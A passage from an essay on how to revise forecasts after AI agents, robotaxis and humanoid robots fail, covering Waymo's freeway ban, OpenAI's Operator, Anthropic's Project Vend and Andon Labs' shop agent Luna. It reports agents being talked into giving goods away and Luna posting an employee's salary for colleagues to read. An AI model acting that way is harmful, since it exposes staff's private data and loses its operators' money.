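| without the skill | 100% | 5% | 21% | 0% |

For the third row, 0.80 × 0.15 is 0.12. The same products for all four rows add up to 0.235, so the third row's probability after the failure is 0.12 / 0.235, or 51%. The company's estimated chance that the next booking fails rises from 23.5% to 67.3%. If the agent then makes the same booking correctly, the estimate falls to 37.5%, and the company can rule out a missing skill. Retrying the job is therefore one of the most informative things the company can do after a failure.

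The failure has such a large effect because the company had no earlier record. After 1,000 successful bookings, the company would have nearly ruled out the last three rows, and one failure would barely change its expectations. A failure caused by cost, access or trust should also change them little. If the hotel blocks all automated visitors, the booking fails whichever row is true, so the company learns nothing about the agent's skill.

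Suppose a new model replaces the old one. The company thinks there is a 25% chance that the new model has inherited the old one's fault, and otherwise knows only as much about it as it knew about the old model before it failed. The probability that the new model's first booking fails is then 0.25 × 67.3% + 0.75 × 23.5%, or about 34%. The old model's failure therefore raises the estimate for the new model by 11 percentage points, compared with 44 for the old model.

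The 25% should depend on the cause of the failure. Computer-use models have often gained missing skills quickly, and the best OSWorld scores rose from 12% to 86% in a little over two years. But if a hotel's ban on automated visitors caused the failure, the ban would also apply to the new model.

### Cruise, Waymo and the freeway ban

The executives who promised driverless cars around 2017 had little evidence that the cars would be safe. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with people ready to take over. By the rule of three, even that many miles without a death could not rule out a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. The mileage showed that the cars could handle a lot of ordinary driving, but not how they would behave in rare emergencies.

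In October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the taxi had not detected that a person was underneath it.

California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The loss of trust and the expense of continuing did more to end the service than the unusual situation that caused the accident.

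Cruise's accident was weak evidence about Waymo's taxis, which used different cars and software, and driverless taxis in general had not failed. By May 2024 Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, and in 2026 it reported more than 500,000, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

Waymo's own failures have been harder to dismiss because one of them recurred after a repair. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company opened California's freeways to its robotaxis in November 2025, paused freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July.

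On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways on 11 November. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and is continuing freeway tests with a person behind the wheel.

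A failure after a repair is evidence about the repair as well as the car. Suppose that in July an observer was 80% sure the fix had worked, and put the chance of another incursion by mid-November at 5% if it had and 60% if it had not. After the November incident, the observer should be only 25% sure that the fix had worked, because (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.25. The DMV seems to have reasoned similarly. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that these incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. It now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

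Waymo's other recent problems have also involved unusual surroundings, including flooded streets, a power cut and crowds at a fireworks display. These problems were hard to predict from average safety figures. The company's reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though its cars drove 18% more miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

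The summer freeway pause had a limited effect on Waymo's business. Its rides in California fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the pause caused the dip. The new ban will probably make some trips longer or impossible, but Waymo still runs on ordinary streets, where it had built most of its service before it offered freeway rides.

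Waymo still uses remote staff, who helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. The rate per mile did not improve from the previous quarter. The cars drove nearly 48% of their miles without a passenger, so Waymo pays for some of this help on miles that earn no fares. Waymo has shown that driverless taxis can attract a lot of customers, but these figures don't show how profitable the taxis can be.

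### Operator and the products that replaced it

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to do jobs such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported that the model behind it completed 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks, up from a previous best of 22.0%, and 87% of the tasks on WebVoyager, which are mostly simple and use live websites. A reader who saw only the WebVoyager figure might have expected a fairly dependable assistant.

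OpenAI also published a more useful forecast of what customers would experience. It gave Operator several requests ten times each, choosing them to illustrate strengths and weaknesses:

| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Create a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a London concert hall, with exact hours and a hint about filters | 8 |
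| Find the same hall without those details | 3 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle that meets several conditions | 3 |
| Format text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |

The two concert hall requests show why a single failure is hard to interpret. The agent had the necessary skill, but it succeeded much less often when the instructions left more to work out. With only ten attempts, the real difference could be smaller than five in ten. The text editor case is closer to a change of surroundings, because OpenAI says the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely seen in training.

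OpenAI treated Operator as an agent that still needed supervision. *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and hand over to the user for passwords and payment details. Operator also declined banking transactions, and it had trouble with slideshows and calendars. The restrictions made it safer, but they also meant that the user had to stay nearby, which removed some of the benefit of delegating.

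A new model raised Operator's OSWorld score to 42.9% a few months later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* reports OpenAI's view that faults in the automatic grading hid much of the improvement, and that the real gain could be closer to 20 points than five. In July 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT and announced that the separate site would close. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, still asked permission before consequential actions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*.

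The same happened to Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it in October 2025 as a rare chance to rethink the browser, and the company began to shut it down less than nine months later. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026), Atlas accounted for 20.3% of the web traffic that one security firm attributed to agents in May 2026, while a rival browser, Comet, accounted for about 47%. Atlas failed as a product, but Comet's larger share suggests that people did want agents in their browsers.

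ChatGPT Work, which replaced Atlas in July 2026, can spend hours on one project and operate programs on the user's own computer, so its job is larger than Operator's was. Users can still approve particular actions, but OpenAI's most advanced models now review significant ones before the agent carries them out. This automatic review makes long unattended jobs practical, provided that the reviewing model doesn't tend to miss the same mistakes as the agent.

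### Project Vend and an AI-run shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested that kind of supervision by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real vending business, a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had already built a benchmark in which language models run a simulated one. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

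Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent that ran a small shop and lost money in the first month or so. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and directed customers' payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced an end to discounts, then brought them back within days.

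Anthropic said it would not hire the agent, but argued that better tools, clearer instructions and newer models could fix most of its mistakes. Whether they would depends on what caused the mistakes. A better stock system should help if the agent sold at a loss because it could not easily see what it had paid, but would make little difference if the agent could not understand profit at all.

The second phase supported the prediction. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weekly losses had largely stopped, even as the business expanded to New York and London. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these compulsory checks one of the most effective changes.

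Anthropic had less success with a second agent, which it added as chief executive to impose discipline on the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. Neither objected to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which US law has banned since 1958, so an employee had to stop it.

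Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures during the same period, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much each contributed. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of haggling, which may explain some of the recovery. The company therefore let Wall Street Journal reporters try to exploit the agent, and they also found ways to get free goods.

In April 2026, Andon Labs set a much harder test by giving an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with three human employees. After five months, just over $60,000 remained and revenue was about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000, which may actually be the remaining balance.

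The shop has probably lost more than the fall in its account balance. If it has spent $40,000 of its budget and $20,000 of revenue, it has paid out about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and about $20,000 in AI model fees come to $57,500, which would leave only about $2,500 for stock and wages, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some bills separately.

Some of this is the agent's fault. It priced a $25 book at $48, posted an employee's salary where colleagues could read it, and approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Andon Labs also had to step in over labour law. But revenue of $4,000 a month would not cover the rent even if the goods were free, and the experiment has no human manager for comparison. So the shop's losses aren't evidence that agents have become worse since the office fridge, which had no rent or staff.

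In *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund says the AI agent Luna can do all the necessary tasks individually but may lack "something more strategic". Benchmarks show the same gap between short tasks and whole jobs. The other founder, Lukas Petersson, concluded that businesses should not give AI full control.

The payments company Klarna reached a similar conclusion with a simpler system. In February 2024, it said its customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to one, but kept the assistant for routine questions.

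### Humanoids at BMW, at home and on stage

Humanoid robots have had fewer public failures of this kind, partly because few of them do paid work. Understanding AI reports that Elon Musk told the audience "Optimus is not a canned video" at the 2024 event where Tesla's robots served drinks. The robots were apparently teleoperated, which undermined the impression that they were autonomous.

BMW's pilot in South Carolina is better evidence. Over ten months in 2025, a Figure 02 robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car.

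The robot did a real job for a long time, which a dance or sprint can't demonstrate. BMW also made the job easier by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the factory's wireless network. The parts, location and movements barely varied. The pilot therefore supports a forecast that humanoids can do repetitive work in a prepared area, but it provides little evidence about how they would perform in a home or on a factory floor where people walk past. It also doesn't show whether a humanoid was the best machine for the job. Ordinary industrial robots already do much of this work, and companies install more than 600,000 of them a year.

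1X's home robot, NEO, will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. 1X advertises the robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans the first American deliveries for 2026. If a household used two hours of help a week and the expert earned $15 an hour (both figures are guesses), the wages would come to about $130 a month, roughly a quarter of the subscription.

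Selling robots that get help from remote workers could be a reasonable business. The Hindustan Times notes that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots, and each difficult job also produces training data. But the customer is buying the work of both a robot and a remote cleaner, and may not want a stranger looking round the bedroom. To judge the robot, outsiders would need to know how many hours of human help it uses and whether that number is falling.

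Shipments are also weak evidence that robots can do useful work. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Yuzhakov, the founder of the Russian robot maker Promobot. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. Only 5%, or about 1,100 robots, went to warehouse logistics, a kind of work that ought to suit them. Chinese state bodies also spent at least $230 million on robots, training systems and demonstration projects in those six months, so part of the growth reflects industrial policy.

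Южаков blames the robots' intelligence more than their bodies. At a training centre in the Chinese city of Liuzhou, humanoids sorted boxes, packed noodles and made coffee at about a fifth of human speed. Robot makers have an interest in describing the problem as one that more training will solve, but the speed alone would put off most employers. The fourfold rise in shipments shows that people want to study and watch humanoids, but it is not a recovery from earlier disappointments about their usefulness.

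### Five kinds of revision

After a failure, people can change the expected date, the task, the amount of human help or the test, or they can abandon the expectation. Each response suits a different cause of failure.

| Revision | Example | Suits a failure in which... |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | Musk's successive robotaxi targets | the skill is missing but improving steadily |
| Narrower task | Waymo on city streets without freeways | the surroundings caused the trouble |
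| Human backup | NEO's remote experts, Klarna's new staff | the skill is unreliable and people can catch the errors |
| Harder test | OSWorld 2.0, Andon Labs' shop | success on the old test no longer says much about the job |
| Abandonment | General Motors and Cruise | the cost of continuing exceeds the likely return |

After a system fails in service, the easiest way to revise a forecast is to pick a later date, but this is often the least informative revision. Forecasters who do this assume that the system was on the right path and only needed more time. If the obstacle is that a robot can't handle unfamiliar objects, or that nobody trusts it near children, adding a year to the forecast doesn't address it.

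Human backup can also hide a lack of progress. Waymo's remote staff and NEO's experts make failures less likely to reach the customer. The amount of help they give is therefore a better measure of the machine's ability than the number of failures customers see.

### Revisions that were too small or too large

Waymo now appears to have changed too little before returning to the freeways in July 2026. The company had found a fault, paused the service, changed the software and then resumed much the same service. A slower return, for instance with a safety driver on routes with active roadworks, might have revealed that the problem remained. In November, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, a larger correction that the evidence justified.

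The opposite mistake is to count failures without allowing for growth. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. The newspaper's own analysis found that crashes per million miles were falling, which shows that a growing service can get more bad press each year even as it becomes safer.

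Giving up on driverless taxis in general because of Cruise was an even larger overreaction. General Motors' decision to leave the business is harder to judge. It had to pay for every further year of development, and the miles Waymo's cars drive without passengers suggest that the business is hard even for the leader. Leaving could have been right for the company even though the technology later worked elsewhere.

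Project Vend shows how quickly a fair judgement of AI can become outdated. After the first phase, it was reasonable to say that an AI agent could not run even a small shop at a profit. Six months later, newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit. Petersson's advice against giving AI full control fits what Luna has done so far, but anyone who follows it should also test the next model rather than assume that one shop's results will always hold.

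Some sceptics have been slow to accept successes. Rodney Brooks declined to count Waymo's service against his prediction, partly because remote staff help the cars. But the California figures show only about four remote interventions per 100 rides, some of them in cars without passengers, so at least 96% of rides involve none. Remote help is therefore no longer a good reason to say that the cars don't drive themselves.

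Optimists who push their predicted date back every year and sceptics who add a condition after every success are both protecting a belief from evidence. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand what result would change their minds. For humanoids, a sceptic could name a share of shipments going to warehouses, well above the present 5%, or a limit on the hours of remote help a home robot needs each week. An optimist could name the same figures and a year for abandoning the prediction if robots have not reached them.
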